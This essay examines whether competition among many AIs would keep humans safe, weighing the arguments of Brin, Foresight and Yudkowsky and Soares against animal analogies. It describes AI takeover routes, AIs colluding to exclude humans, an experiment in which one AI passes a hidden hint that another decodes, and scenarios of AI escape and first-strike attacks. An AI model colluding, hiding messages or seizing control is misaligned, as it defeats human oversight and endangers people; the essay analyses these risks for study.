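# Whether rivalry among AI systems would protect humans

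## The question and the terms it needs

Much of the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how people could control systems more capable than themselves. One proposed answer is that if many powerful AIs compete, none of them can harm humanity, because the others will notice and restrain it. Opponents compare people in such a world to animals today. Human powers have fought and traded with one another for thousands of years, and animals have gained very little from the balance of power between them.

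David Brin, a science-fiction writer and a physicist by training, made the hopeful case in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He argues that societies have found only one way to limit predation by the powerful, which is to set elites against each other in arenas with rules, such as courts, markets and elections. He expects future AIs to act too fast for people to follow, so that only other AIs will be able to catch one that lies or cheats. People should therefore "sic them on each other", and reward any AI that exposes another's misconduct with more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. This requires AIs to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Brin would have each powerful system keep a registered core in a specific piece of hardware. Customers and rival AIs could query that core before doing business with the system, and would shun any system without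 one.

In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, a blog post about the essay, Brin (2023) lists the pictures of AI he is arguing against: the corporate slave, the blob that spreads everywhere, and the single all-absorbing "skynet". He admits in the essay that he does not know whether his alternative will work, but he thinks nothing else can. Brin (2026) still calls reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators.

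The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, reaches a similar view through political theory in its book *Gaming the Future*. The book's chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, takes the US Constitution as its model. The drafters gave each official as little power as the job allowed and set institutions with conflicting aims against one another. They accepted a slow and quarrelsome government in order to avoid tyranny. On this view, an AI that is one small player among many would have its own reason to defend the common rules, because those rules let it make use of everyone else's work. The chapter quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor, and the engineer Eric Drexler, who suggested in the 1980s that AI systems could control other AI systems. The Foresight Institute also hosts a page that traces the idea to *Mind Children*,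 a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

These proposals conflate whether rivalry would stop any single AI from taking everything with whether humans would be safe if it did. Rivalry might prevent a takeover by one AI and still leave people with nothing, since an AI that guards its own holdings against other AIs has no need to guard anyone else's. In a 2022 reply to the Foresight book, the blogger Bayesian Investor described the worry that AIs could have excellent checks and balances among themselves and still rule humans as an unchecked government that barely needs its subjects.

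Brin's scheme offers a partial answer, because people decide what counts as misconduct and reward the informers. But it works only while people own something that the AIs want and cannot get elsewhere. Preventing a takeover can also be dangerous. The Foresight Institute points out that anyone who sees a rival about to gain control of the world has reason to destroy that rival first, and that several militaries have nuclear weapons. Such a strike might well prevent one AI from taking over the world, but it would still kill people.

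So the safety of humans needs an argument of its own, even if one grants that the AIs will stay rivals.

### The basic terms

In a *multipolar world*, several AI systems, or groups of them, are powerful and none can overrule all the others. For example, one AI might manage most of the world's shipping, another might run a large country's army, and a third might control the factories that make computer chips. Each could hurt the others, but none could give the others orders.

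A *single takeover* happens when one AI system, or copies of it sharing one aim, gains lasting control of the world. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the Foresight chapter, has suggested that an AI might do this by breaking through computer security and then running millions of cooperating copies of itself, using stolen computing power to improve its own intelligence, developing new weapons, or blackmailing national leaders.

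A *misaligned AI* pursues goals that its makers and users do not want. A mild example would be a trading program that has learned to produce good-looking accounts when its owners want honest profit. Two AIs can also work together against their instructions. In an experiment by de Witt and colleagues, which the Foresight chapter retells, the researchers gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft, told it not to disclose the information, and allowed it to talk about the weather. When they asked it about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers missed the warning, but a second AI understood it and gave investment advice based on it. The experiment gave the first AI an obvious way to pass on a hint, so the result is better evidence that AIs can do this than that they are inclined to.

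In a *slow failure*, humans lose control to misaligned AIs over years rather than in a sudden seizure of power. Companies might hand purchasing to AIs, then hiring, then their dealings with regulators, because competitors that do so earn more. The AIs would also write the reports that managers use to judge them. After ten years, humans would be unable to take back control, and they would have lost it too gradually for anyone to say when.

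*Takeoff speed* is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A company two months ahead of the field will have strong competitors throughout a ten-year takeoff, but may have none by the end of a two-month one. Bayesian Investor thinks the number of comparable AIs depends largely on takeoff speed. If simple fixes would bring large gains in intelligence, the first developer to find them gets a big advantage. If such gains are scarce, the strongest AI may be no more dangerous than a large corporation, and a modest alliance of other AIs could defeat it.

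### How the question arose

The question developed in arguments about slow failure, in which many AIs, doing many jobs for many owners, gradually come to run things. Some readers thought this looked safer than a takeover by a single AI. They reasoned that AIs with different goals would get in each other's way, and that a group that moved against humanity would meet resistance from human-led groups and from other AIs with a stake in the existing order.

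Critics replied that humans would fare no better with many AIs than with one. They argued that capable AIs would make any bargain that benefited both sides, even if they belonged to rival countries or companies, and that these bargains need not benefit humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

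Bayesian Investor, responding to both Yudkowsky and the Foresight book, could not tell which was nearer the truth, but he did identify the different assumptions behind their disagreement. The Foresight book assumes inequalities of power like those within human societies, where a weaker party can still vote, sue, strike or leave. Yudkowsky assumes something closer to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and a better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees. Much therefore depends on how wide the gap between people and AIs becomes, which the number of AIs does not determine.

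### A scale of outcomes

"Safe" can mean anything from staying alive to staying in control, so two people who disagree about whether rivalry makes humans safe may only be using the word differently. Five outcomes, ordered from worst to best, are enough to distinguish these meanings.

| Outcome | What it means for people |
|---|---|
| Killed | All or nearly all humans die, whether or not any AI intended it. |
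| Displaced and impoverished | Humans live, but AIs take over the land, energy and income they depend on. |
| Surviving without power | People keep a modest living and perhaps their customs, for as long as the AIs tolerate it. |
| Comfortable but without power | People live well, while AIs make every decision of consequence. |
| Still in charge | People can overrule the AIs and change course. |

AIs could cause the worst outcomes without being hostile to humans. Computers give off heat, and Bayesian Investor notes that a large enough population of AIs would warm the Earth until there was little room left for biological life. The AIs might not care, or they might decide that human safety requires turning everyone into software, with or without consent. His example of a small group living inside a stronger society is the Amish, the North American religious communities that limit their use of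 modern technology. They thrive at present, but they could not sustain their way of life in Europe, and he calls their position fairly tenuous. Humans who survived without power would be in roughly the same position, although the Amish have legal rights that people might lack among AIs.

His example of comfort without power is the pet cat. Humans feed cats, stroke them and pay for their vet care, but they also decide among themselves to have them spayed, and cats have no influence on that decision. People can hope for a gentler version, like the one the economist Robin Hanson describes on Overcoming Bias, in which humans are retirees whose property the robots' law protects.

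Some people refuse even a comfortable life on those terms. In *AI #197*, a December 2026 issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many people had come out against handing the future over to AIs, and he agrees with them. He also reported that more people were recognizing that the pressure towards a handover would be very strong, even if the AIs shared human aims, because every known alternative looks worse in some way.

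A world with many AIs is not necessarily better than a world with one. *Gaming the Future* treats a takeover by any single power as something to prevent at all costs. Bayesian Investor objects to "at all costs" because he would much rather live under an AI dictator that accurately reflected Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead. He reasons that he and Putin share an enormous number of goals because both are human. He therefore ranks a single ruler with recognisably human aims above a balance of power among AIs without such aims.

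### How close the developers are

Several companies are now close enough in capability to make a multipolar world plausible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single capabilities index and records which model leads it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts models rather than companies, so some of these changes were between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in December 2024. It also counts every increase in the top score as a change of leader, including some within the margin of error.

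The autumn of 2026 gives a clearer case, with different companies at the top. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), which maintains another index, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon a day later and claimed first place with 59. By 17 November the order was Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra, then Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But the scores are close only near the top. In October the best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, trailed the leader by 12 points.

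Whether a lead of a few weeks matters depends on how fast takeoff is, and some well-known forecasters now expect a fast takeoff. In *AI #194* (November 2026), Zvi reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario puts an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, in 2027, and that Paul Christiano sees a "material risk" of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Zvi also thinks there is a real danger, but he thinks many people have revised their expectations too far. If the fast forecasts are right, how close the companies are now may be a poor guide to how many powerful AIs there will be.

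Rivalry between companies is not yet rivalry between AIs with their own aims. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete for customers, and their models mostly do the jobs those customers set. Two banks that are trying to ruin each other may both use copies of one model, but that does not make the copies rivals. The models are also not ready to act as independent powers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

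Separate makers do not guarantee separate aims either. Bayesian Investor considers a world with a vast number of AIs, each holding roughly human values with some random mistakes. If the mistakes were independent and the AIs had equal bargaining power, the mistakes would cancel out and the AIs' consensus would match what people want. He thinks it wildly optimistic to expect mostly independent mistakes. If the AIs err in the same direction, adding more of them does not correct the mistake. Brin treats separate AI individuals as something people still urgently need to create before competition among AIs can have the effect he wants.

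## The argument from animals, premise by premise

Yudkowsky (2022) gives the shortest statement of the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Point 34 concerns a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, with different goals. Yudkowsky thinks such a world has an obvious equilibrium, in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that people cannot take part in the AIs' agreements, partly because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In point 35 he adds that AIs able to reason about each other's code can probably act as a single agent, so attempts to play them off against each other will stop working.

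Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added animals to the argument of point 34 in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the page *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* they say it is hard to predict whether there will be several comparable AIs, since one might pull far ahead or several might build a joint successor. They then suppose there will be a civilization of AIs, with laws and property, and ask whether people would be safe in it.

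Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that rivalry among AI systems would protect humans, because human law gives other animals no rights beyond those that human values and tastes happen to favour, such as limited protection for pets and ecosystems. Humans did not respect the property of the now-extinct dodo or, until fairly recently, that of humans from other cultures. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs deciding what each of them owns. The AIs would not need to declare that most of the Earth belongs to humans if humans could offer little resistance.

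Yudkowsky and Soares think it unlikely that AIs would distrust another AI, and refuse to deal with it, because it had robbed people. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer is a thief, and AIs could likewise respect each other's property while taking what humans own.

Yudkowsky and Soares's longest example is a city that belongs to mice. By law the mice own most of the property, and the humans must use it for the mice's benefit. The mice also make all the big decisions, perhaps by running over a board with the options written on it, and the humans must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the mice would end up with little or no real power. They claim only that such a lopsided arrangement is unstable, not that they know when a revolution would come or what government would follow. They concede that the prediction is not certain.

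Ownership complicates the example of the hen. She lives in the man's own barn, so a neighbour who took her eggs would be a thief. Human law protects her from strangers, but for the owner's sake, and he may still eat her. If one AI had a use for people, they might have the same kind of protection from other AIs.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Stronger rivals spare a weaker party only if it has weight in their contest, if at least one of them values it, or if rules that they enforce on each other cover it.
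2. Humans would have no weight.
3. No rival would value humans enough to protect them.
4. The rivals' rules need not cover humans.

So rivalry among AIs would leave humans where a single takeover would.

A party has *weight* if it can affect who wins or how hard it is to win. A rival *values* a party if it cares about that party or finds it useful. To *spare* people is to leave them alive and with enough to live on, though perhaps without any power.

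The conclusion does not follow as the argument stands, because the rivals' rules might cover humans even if they need not, and humans would then be better off than under a single takeover. The conclusion requires the stronger premise that the rules would not cover humans. Yudkowsky and Soares make both claims. They call it "entirely possible" for AIs to betray human property rights while respecting their own, which is the weaker claim. They also expect all AIs to "drastically prefer" that outcome, which comes close to the stronger one.

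### A village between two armies

The first premise is a list of protections, and one counterexample is enough to show that the list is incomplete. Suppose two armies face each other across a valley with a village in the middle. The villagers could not help either side, neither general cares about them, and no law protects them. Either army could easily sack the village, but both leave it alone because their soldiers would have their backs to the enemy while sacking it.

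One could defend the premise by saying that the village does have weight, because attacking it would affect the battle. But that weight comes from where the villagers live, and they would keep it however weak or foolish they were. If location can give a group weight, then a wide gap in ability between AIs and humans no longer shows that humans would have none. It seems better to treat exposure to a rival as a separate protection and ask how long it would last.

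This protection would probably not last long against very capable attackers. The village is safe only while sacking it would tie up a noticeable part of an army, and a stronger army would need a smaller part of its forces. An AI with a weapon that killed people without distracting it from its rivals would hardly expose itself to them. The two generals could also declare a truce and divide the loot, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expects of superintelligences. Or each might fear that the other will take the village first, in which case their rivalry would give both a reason to attack sooner.

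Some creatures survive because nobody wants what they have. Insects in a remote forest can live alongside humans for centuries without being useful to them, but only until someone wants the forest. AIs that kept expanding would eventually want most places with land, minerals or energy.

### Whether humans would have weight

The premise that humans would have no weight depends more than the other three on the gap in ability between AIs and humans. AIs would have to be ahead in everything that could decide the contest, including weapons, industry and persuasion. Yudkowsky and Soares think they would be, and describe minds so fast that people would seem to them little more than statues. Another page of the supplement, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* (Sable is the AI in the book's story), compares the gap to the one between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains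 are in some sense very similar to human brains, yet only humans built a technological civilization. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that AIs will cross a similar boundary, but they admit that there may not be one and say that their argument does not require it.

AIs that improved at the same pace would remain rivals, but they might all become far more capable than humans. Evidence that the AIs are similarly capable is therefore not evidence that people will influence the outcome. People would have influence if the AIs still needed something people control, such as power stations, chip factories or legal permission to operate.

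A weak party might also matter when the rivals are closely matched. If two AIs each command about half of the world's industry, the side that humanity joins could win. A commenter's summary of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* contains a reply to this, in the form of an analogy. The leader of a developing country tries to play off two rival industrial nations that both want to exploit the country. But the two nations communicate better with each other than with the leader. They see through the scheme, and each knows that the other has too.

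The story is invented, and it depends on the visitors having more to gain from exploiting the country than from beating each other. Two nations already at war might instead pay well for the use of a port. Still, the story illustrates that holding something valuable is not enough to give a party influence. The party must also be able to bargain with it, and the other side may be much better at bargaining.

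In *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), Bayesian Investor makes the same point with a kindergarten. Children who want more cookies than the teachers allow could in principle organize and negotiate, but one class is too small to have much bargaining power. The teachers belong to larger organizations and can draw on a century of experience with children, while the children leave within a year, before they learn much about teachers. He expects AIs to have a similar advantage over people, apart from any difference in intelligence, but thinks it will take time to develop, because humans evolved to understand other humans and developers will probably not select AIs for that skill. People may have some negotiating power in the meantime, but he cannot tell what it would get them.

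The kindergarten example also shows that weight can matter very little for safety. The children lose the argument about cookies but are still quite safe, because the adults care about them.

### Whether any rival would value humans

Whether an AI cares about people depends on its goals, and a gap in ability doesn't show what those goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, they argue that a thousand AIs are no help if they all want slightly different strange things. They accept that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might make a deal that gave people a tenth of the universe. But they think developers are nowhere near able to hit such a narrow target even 10 percent of the time. A dependable method for making some AIs care about people would refute the premise on their own terms.

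Usefulness does depend on ability. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans are useful for many things but are the best available option for very few. A human and an AI playing chess together beat a human but lose to an AI playing alone. Doctors working with an AI often diagnose worse than the AI does alone. Even an AI that wanted a variety of opinions could do better by designing minds that differ from one another more than people do and use less energy.

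*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* takes a more hopeful lesson from animals. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to question the assumption that a powerful AI would use its power against people. In one example, wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone. The wolves catch rodents more successfully among the herd than away from it. Humans and bees also get along, despite the vast gap between them.

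The bees are a good answer to the view that a wide gap makes the weaker party worthless, but a weaker answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose claim is about replacement. Farmers rely on bees because they have no cheaper way to pollinate most crops, and a farmer who could buy a better pollinator would have less reason to look after a hive. Humans would be in the bees' position only if AIs needed work done that machines could not do more cheaply. Chess and medical diagnosis are too narrow to show that no such work will remain, but they do show that people can become superfluous in a demanding job while still being very good at it.

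### Whether the rules would cover humans

To leave humans out of their rules, AIs would have to agree on an exception and trust each other not to widen it. Humans already do this with hens. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be even easier for AIs, because AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds and humans could not take part in that inspection.

Bayesian Investor explains why ability matters to this premise. The Foresight Institute is hopeful about any future in which all dealings are voluntary, and he accepts that most people have gained as voluntary cooperation has spread. But he does not see why this would persuade humans to stop spaying cats. One possible reason is that a simple rule for everyone works better than a complicated set of rules. He thinks this is probably true for humans, who are bad at agreeing on complicated rules. It may not be true for AIs that can judge such rules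 better, and those AIs would lose little by protecting one another and leaving humans out.

The premise would therefore fail if AIs found exceptions as troublesome as people do. It would also fail if they had no better way to judge a partner's honesty than by watching how it treats outsiders, because an AI that cheated its human customers would then lose business with other AIs.

Rules can also exclude people without naming them. Bayesian Investor guesses that farmers and foragers disagree about who owns sheep that roam more or less freely. Farmers consider the sheep their property, while foragers think nobody owns a sheep until someone kills it. If the farmers are stronger and their law prevails, a forager who hunts as his parents did becomes a thief. AIs might similarly expect much stricter compliance with contracts than people do. Bayesian Investor wonders whether they would hesitate to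 sign another contract with a human who had missed a deadline by five seconds. People could then have full legal rights and still find that hardly anyone would deal with them.

### No guarantee, or no difference

The argument could have a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that rivalry among AIs does not guarantee human safety. The strong conclusion is that rivalry makes no difference, so people should expect the same treatment from 20 AIs as from one.

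Yudkowsky and Soares draw both the weak and the strong conclusion. Their weak conclusion is that a plan which needs AIs to struggle to coordinate is "not off to a good start". Their strong one is that it "doesn't really matter" whether one AI or a collection of them gains power at humanity's expense, which they write when explaining why their story has only one AI. Bayesian Investor goes only about as far as the weak conclusion. He thinks checks and balances among AIs would at best leave humans in a precarious position.

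The weak conclusion needs only the possibility that humans would lack every protection at once, and none of the objections so far rules that out. The strong conclusion depends on how rivalry compares with a takeover by a single AI. After a single takeover, there is no contest that people could influence, no rival that an attacker would be exposed to, and no law among equals. People survive only if the one AI values them. Rivalry adds other ways to survive, and the strong conclusion is true only if none of these gives any protection, or if the extra dangers of rivalry happen to cancel them out. Someone who thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the AIs' rules would cover humans would have a reason to doubt the strong conclusion, but would still be reckless to rely on rivalry.

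*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) gives a more specific reason to doubt the strong conclusion. The essay contrasts a single all-controlling AI with a lasting balance among many, and argues that existing property can carry over only into a world with many independent agents. A single all-controlling AI would not need property law, so people would keep what they owned only as long as the AI allowed it. If the essay is right, human ownership needs rivalry among AIs to survive, although rivalry alone may not be enough.

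The mouse city supports the weak conclusion. Its many humans presumably quarrel, but it is hard to believe that their quarrels would keep the mice in charge. The example does not support the strong conclusion, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not compare the city with one that has a single human ruler. They also predict only that the mice would lose power. The humans might then poison the mice or build them a large, comfortable enclosure.

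The city is unstable largely because the mice own so much. Almost any human in it could get a better house by ignoring the law. Suppose instead that the mice own one barn and the humans own everything else. Taking the barn would gain the humans very little, and they would have to settle who got it. The mice might keep it for generations because taking it wasn't worth the trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is much less convincing in this case.

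People now own nearly everything, so AIs that overtook them soon would find something like the original city. But AIs might go on to build an economy far larger than the present one. Human property would then shrink to the barn's size relative to the whole, without anyone having taken it. If AIs still need people's cooperation until the human share has become small, there may never be a time when robbing people is both easy and very profitable. But if AIs stop needing that cooperation while people still own most of the world, the mouse city is the right comparison.

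Yudkowsky has warned against expecting AIs to spare humans just because they would lose little by it. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* is his reply to people who think that AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. Earth takes up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the area around the Sun, so leaving a gap for its sunlight would reduce the energy the AI collects by that fraction. He compares this to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77.18, and he argues that an AI would no more give up Earth's sunlight because the loss is small than Arnault would send a stranger $77.18 because he would never miss it.

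Arnault does not take $77.18 from strangers, either. Earth already receives its sunlight, so comparing that sunlight to a gift works only if the AI owes Earth nothing, which is the point in dispute. The comparison is more convincing as a point about effort. The humans in the city can spare the barn by doing nothing, but the AI would have to design its shell to let sunlight reach Earth, and if it did not value people, it would need some other reason to do so.

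Owning little didn't save the dodo either. Unlike the dodo, though, the mice have a title to the barn that humans recognize. How long they keep the barn depends on how long humans honour that title, since the mice cannot defend it themselves.

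## What happens to bystanders when stronger parties compete

The mouse city and the village between two armies are invented examples, but animals have lived through many real human rivalries. They are nearly always bystanders, affected by the contest but too weak to influence its outcome. Their experience is the best available evidence of how often such bystanders gain or lose, and why.

### War and wildlife in African parks

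Soldiers shoot wild animals, but fighting also drives away farmers, loggers and hunters, so war could in principle be good for wildlife. Studies of single places had found both losses and gains. Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle, ecologists then at Princeton University, measured the overall effect on large mammals in Africa in a 2018 *Nature* paper. According to Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa* (2018), Daskin searched nearly 500 sources for estimates of a species' numbers in a protected area in at least two different years between 1946 and 2010. He calculated how fast each population had grown or shrunk, then used armed conflict databases to find how often war had reached the area. The analysis covered 253 populations of 36 species, from antelopes to elephants, in 126 protected areas across 19 countries.

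Wildlife populations held steady in peaceful areas. They shrank with as little as one year of conflict in every two to five decades, and almost always shrank where war was frequent. The frequency of conflict predicted the trend better than anything else Daskin and Pringle examined. The number of people killed, drought, mining and corruption had no detectable effect.

Daskin guesses that most of the harm comes from weakened institutions, since the presence of war mattered and its bloodiness did not. Rangers leave, on this view, and a country at war stops paying for conservation. Gaynor, Fiorella and colleagues (2016), in *War and wildlife*, came to a similar view after reviewing 144 case studies from around the world. Of the 24 ways they identified that war affects animals, the most common was weaker law enforcement, which came up in about half of the cases. Harmful effects appeared in 94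 percent of the cases and beneficial effects in 33 percent. They counted every effect that a case study suggested, even on anecdotal evidence, so these percentages do not measure how much harm or good each effect did.

Mozambique's Gorongosa National Park, which gave Daskin and Pringle the idea for their study, lost more than 90 percent of its large plant-eaters during the civil war of 1977 to 1992. Soldiers, militias and refugees passed through the park, and displaced people kept hunting there for years after the peace. By the early 2000s, aerial surveys found fewer than 100 each of buffalo, hippos, wildebeest and zebra. Park staff, the government and a nonprofit then set out to restore the wildlife by suppressing illegal hunting and offering nearby villagers schooling and jobs. Because of their efforts, the park's wildlife had recovered to 80 percent of its pre-war numbers by 2018. Pringle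 thinks other parks could recover too, because few of the populations in the study had disappeared entirely.

Other research mostly agrees that war is bad for animals. Daskin and Pringle (2022), in *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*, knew of only one other large-scale study of war and wildlife trends. That study compared maps of conflicts with maps of species' ranges, as Wildlife Conservation Society's *Armed Conflicts a Threat to Wildlife* explains. About 80 percent of land mammals and birds shared some of their range with a conflict between 1989 and 2018, and threatened species that did so tended to decline. A species' range can overlap with a conflict without the animals encountering any fighting, so the 80 percent measures how widespread war is, not how much harm it does. Surveys before and after a war are better evidence. Beyers, Hart and colleagues (2011), in *Resource Wars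 and Conflict Ivory*, compared such surveys in a forest reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo and found that the civil war there coincided with the loss of nearly half the elephants.

Animals in a wildlife park do well in peacetime because people pay rangers to protect them, and war seems to hurt them mainly by ending that protection. Humans living among rival AIs might likewise be harmed more by losing their protection than by being caught in the fighting. If humans had no protection to begin with, peace between the AIs would do little to make them safer.

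All of this research compares war with peace, and in both cases many human powers shared the world. There are no data on parks under a single world ruler. The findings are a good reason to doubt that bystanders gain when rivals fight, but they do not show whether many rivals are worse for bystanders than a single power.

### Horses, whales and cranes

Armies in the First World War needed horses to pull guns and carry supplies. The British Army had about 25,000 horses in August 1914 and took well over 100,000 more from farms and businesses within weeks. A widely repeated estimate is that eight million horses, mules and donkeys died on all sides, many from exhaustion, hunger and disease. British vets treated hundreds of thousands of sick and wounded horses and sent most back to work. When the war ended, the army sold tens of thousands of the survivors abroad, some to butchers.

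Premise 1 counts usefulness as one way a rival can value a weaker party, and the horses were extremely useful. But each army valued them for what they could do against the other army, and a general who rested his horses while the enemy worked theirs risked losing the war. Being conscripted like this can kill a bystander that would have lived quietly if nobody had needed it.

Armies use wild animals too. Gaynor and colleagues describe militias that eat them or sell their ivory to pay for the fighting. In 2007, Congolese rebels used gorillas as hostages, threatening to kill them if officials retaliated against a rebel advance. The threat made sense only because the officials cared about gorillas. Other fighters in the same country tried to win foreign sympathy by promising to protect the northern white rhinoceros. The rhinoceros has since died out in the wild, and the last two, both females,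 live in captivity in Kenya.

Whalers had less reason than generals to keep their animals alive. By the early twentieth century they could catch and process almost any whale in any ocean. Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014) estimate in *Emptying the oceans* that whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999. Boston Magazine's *New Bedford Scientist* reports that these included nearly a million fin whales and 379,000 blue whales, and that only about 10,000 blue whales remain. According to Clapham, two-thirds of the kills took place in or near the Antarctic. Nobody owned the whales there, so a crew that spared one could expect another crew to kill it.

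The whaling countries had rules. After the Second World War, the International Whaling Commission set a yearly limit for the whole Antarctic, but for years it did not divide the limit among countries, so each fleet tried to catch as much as it could before the limit was reached. Some also cheated. Rocha and colleagues put the Soviet catch over the century at 534,204 whales, about a third of which the Soviet Union never reported to the commission. Most commercial whaling stopped only with a moratorium in the 1980s. So whalers killed huge numbers of whales despite the last protection in premise 1, rules that the rivals were supposed to enforce on each other.

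Rivalry sped up the slaughter of whales, but a single owner might not have saved them either. The mathematician Colin Clark pointed out in the 1970s that because whales breed slowly, an owner who cared only about money could make more by killing them all and investing the proceeds.

The best-known case of animals benefiting from a conflict is in Korea. Under the armistice of 1953, both armies withdrew two kilometres from the line between them, which left a strip about four kilometres wide and 250 long that neither could occupy. Daskin and Pringle report that white-naped cranes, Asiatic black bears and Amur goral, a goat-like animal, now live there, all of them at risk elsewhere. The cranes had no influence on the conflict, neither army valued them, and the armistice was not about them. Their benefiting anyway is a real counterexample to premise 1, much like the imagined village.

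Such refuges tend to depend on the conflict continuing. During Colombia's civil war, militias ordered people to leave up to 30 percent of forests standing, because the trees hid their camps, coca and weapons. After the peace agreement, fires in protected areas that rebels had controlled increased by 600 percent between 2017 and 2018. A refuge can also help one bystander at another's expense. Elephants multiplied during Zimbabwe's war of the 1970s, apparently because the bush was too dangerous for poachers, and then destroyed woodland that other species needed.

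The land around the Chornobyl nuclear plant in Ukraine is a wildlife refuge because people left it after the radiation, not because of rivalry. Bears and lynx had returned to the 2,600-square-kilometre zone before Russian forces occupied it for 36 days in 2022. University of Freiburg's *Wildlife in Chornobyl is changing its behaviour during Russian invasion* (2026) describes what happened to the animals, using pictures recovered from 31 cameras that researchers had left there to watch lynx. Red deer and foxes became less active at night than in the year before, and the cameras recorded fewer roe deer as the fighting intensified. The cameras recorded changes in behaviour, so the researchers could not tell whether the populations had shrunk.

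### What the rivals have to intend

These cases involve four mechanisms, which differ in what the rivals must want from the bystander and in what would end each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What the rivals want from the bystander | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage, including the loss of protection | Nothing | Peace, or an effort to avoid the harm |
| Conscription | Its labour, its body or its value as a hostage | A cheaper substitute, or the end of the contest |
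| A race to use up what nobody owns | Often nothing | An owner who wants to keep it, or limits that rivals can check |
| Refuge where rivals block each other | Nothing | Victory for one side, or a peace that opens the land |

Conscription depends on what the rivals intend for the bystander, while refuge depends on each rival wanting to keep the other out. Collateral damage requires no intention to harm anyone but the enemy. The whalers wanted whales, but a race can also ruin a bystander that nobody wants. Fleets competing for fish, for example, can starve seabirds that eat the same fish. AIs could therefore kill people without any ill will towards them, by fighting each other or by racing for something that people need.

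### The same mechanisms among AIs

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. One begins slowly, as companies hand even management to AI to keep up with competitors. The automated firms mine, build, ship and generate power for one another until they no longer need to buy anything from outside the group. This network, which Critch calls a production web, keeps growing and gradually uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

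Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that would go much the same way whichever agents carried out its parts. In such a market, closing one ruthless firm would change little, because another would take its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, recommends studying the structure of the whole market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, instead of what particular firms might do.

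The production web kills people only if the firms' owners and governments fail to stop it. A firm whose AI served its shareholders could join the network, work as efficiently as the others and spend its profits on what the shareholders want, presumably including breathable air. But it would pay the whole cost of protecting the air and share the benefit with its competitors, so every firm has a reason to leave the expense to others. Human industries have the same problem with pollution, which governments partly solve by law. Critch's story is plausible only if governments can no longer do this, perhaps because the firms change too quickly or officials have come to depend on them.

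Better cooperation among the AIs might not help humans. If the AIs could make binding agreements, they would avoid the whalers' mistake of depleting a shared resource they wanted to go on using, such as copper, but they would not have the same reason to preserve the oxygen that humans breathe.

A fight between AIs could harm people more quickly. A speculative essay by A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one AI destroying another in seconds with a cyberattack and physical attacks on its backups. People might notice only infrastructure failures and strange faults in public services. The essay assumes that striking first is the safest policy for an AI with rivals. But it would not be the safest policy for an AI that could not be sure of finding every backup, and the essay acknowledges that finding them all would be hard. It also predicts that the war would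 leave a single winner, in which case the rivalry would end too soon to protect anyone.

A slower conflict seems more plausible and could be worse for people. Two AIs might attack each other's data centres, which use the same power lines and communications networks as hospitals and food distributors. If the African parks are a guide, the attacks would do less harm than the breakdown of ordinary services afterwards. This assumes that AIs and people still rely on the same infrastructure, which would give each AI some reason to avoid damaging it.

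Rival AIs might also take power from humans without fighting each other or planning together. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has described such a takeover, which might begin with one AI escaping its operators and taking over some computers. Other AIs would see that human control was failing and take what they could, much as strangers loot shops during a blackout. None of them would need to trust the others, so suspicion among rival AIs would not prevent this kind of takeover.

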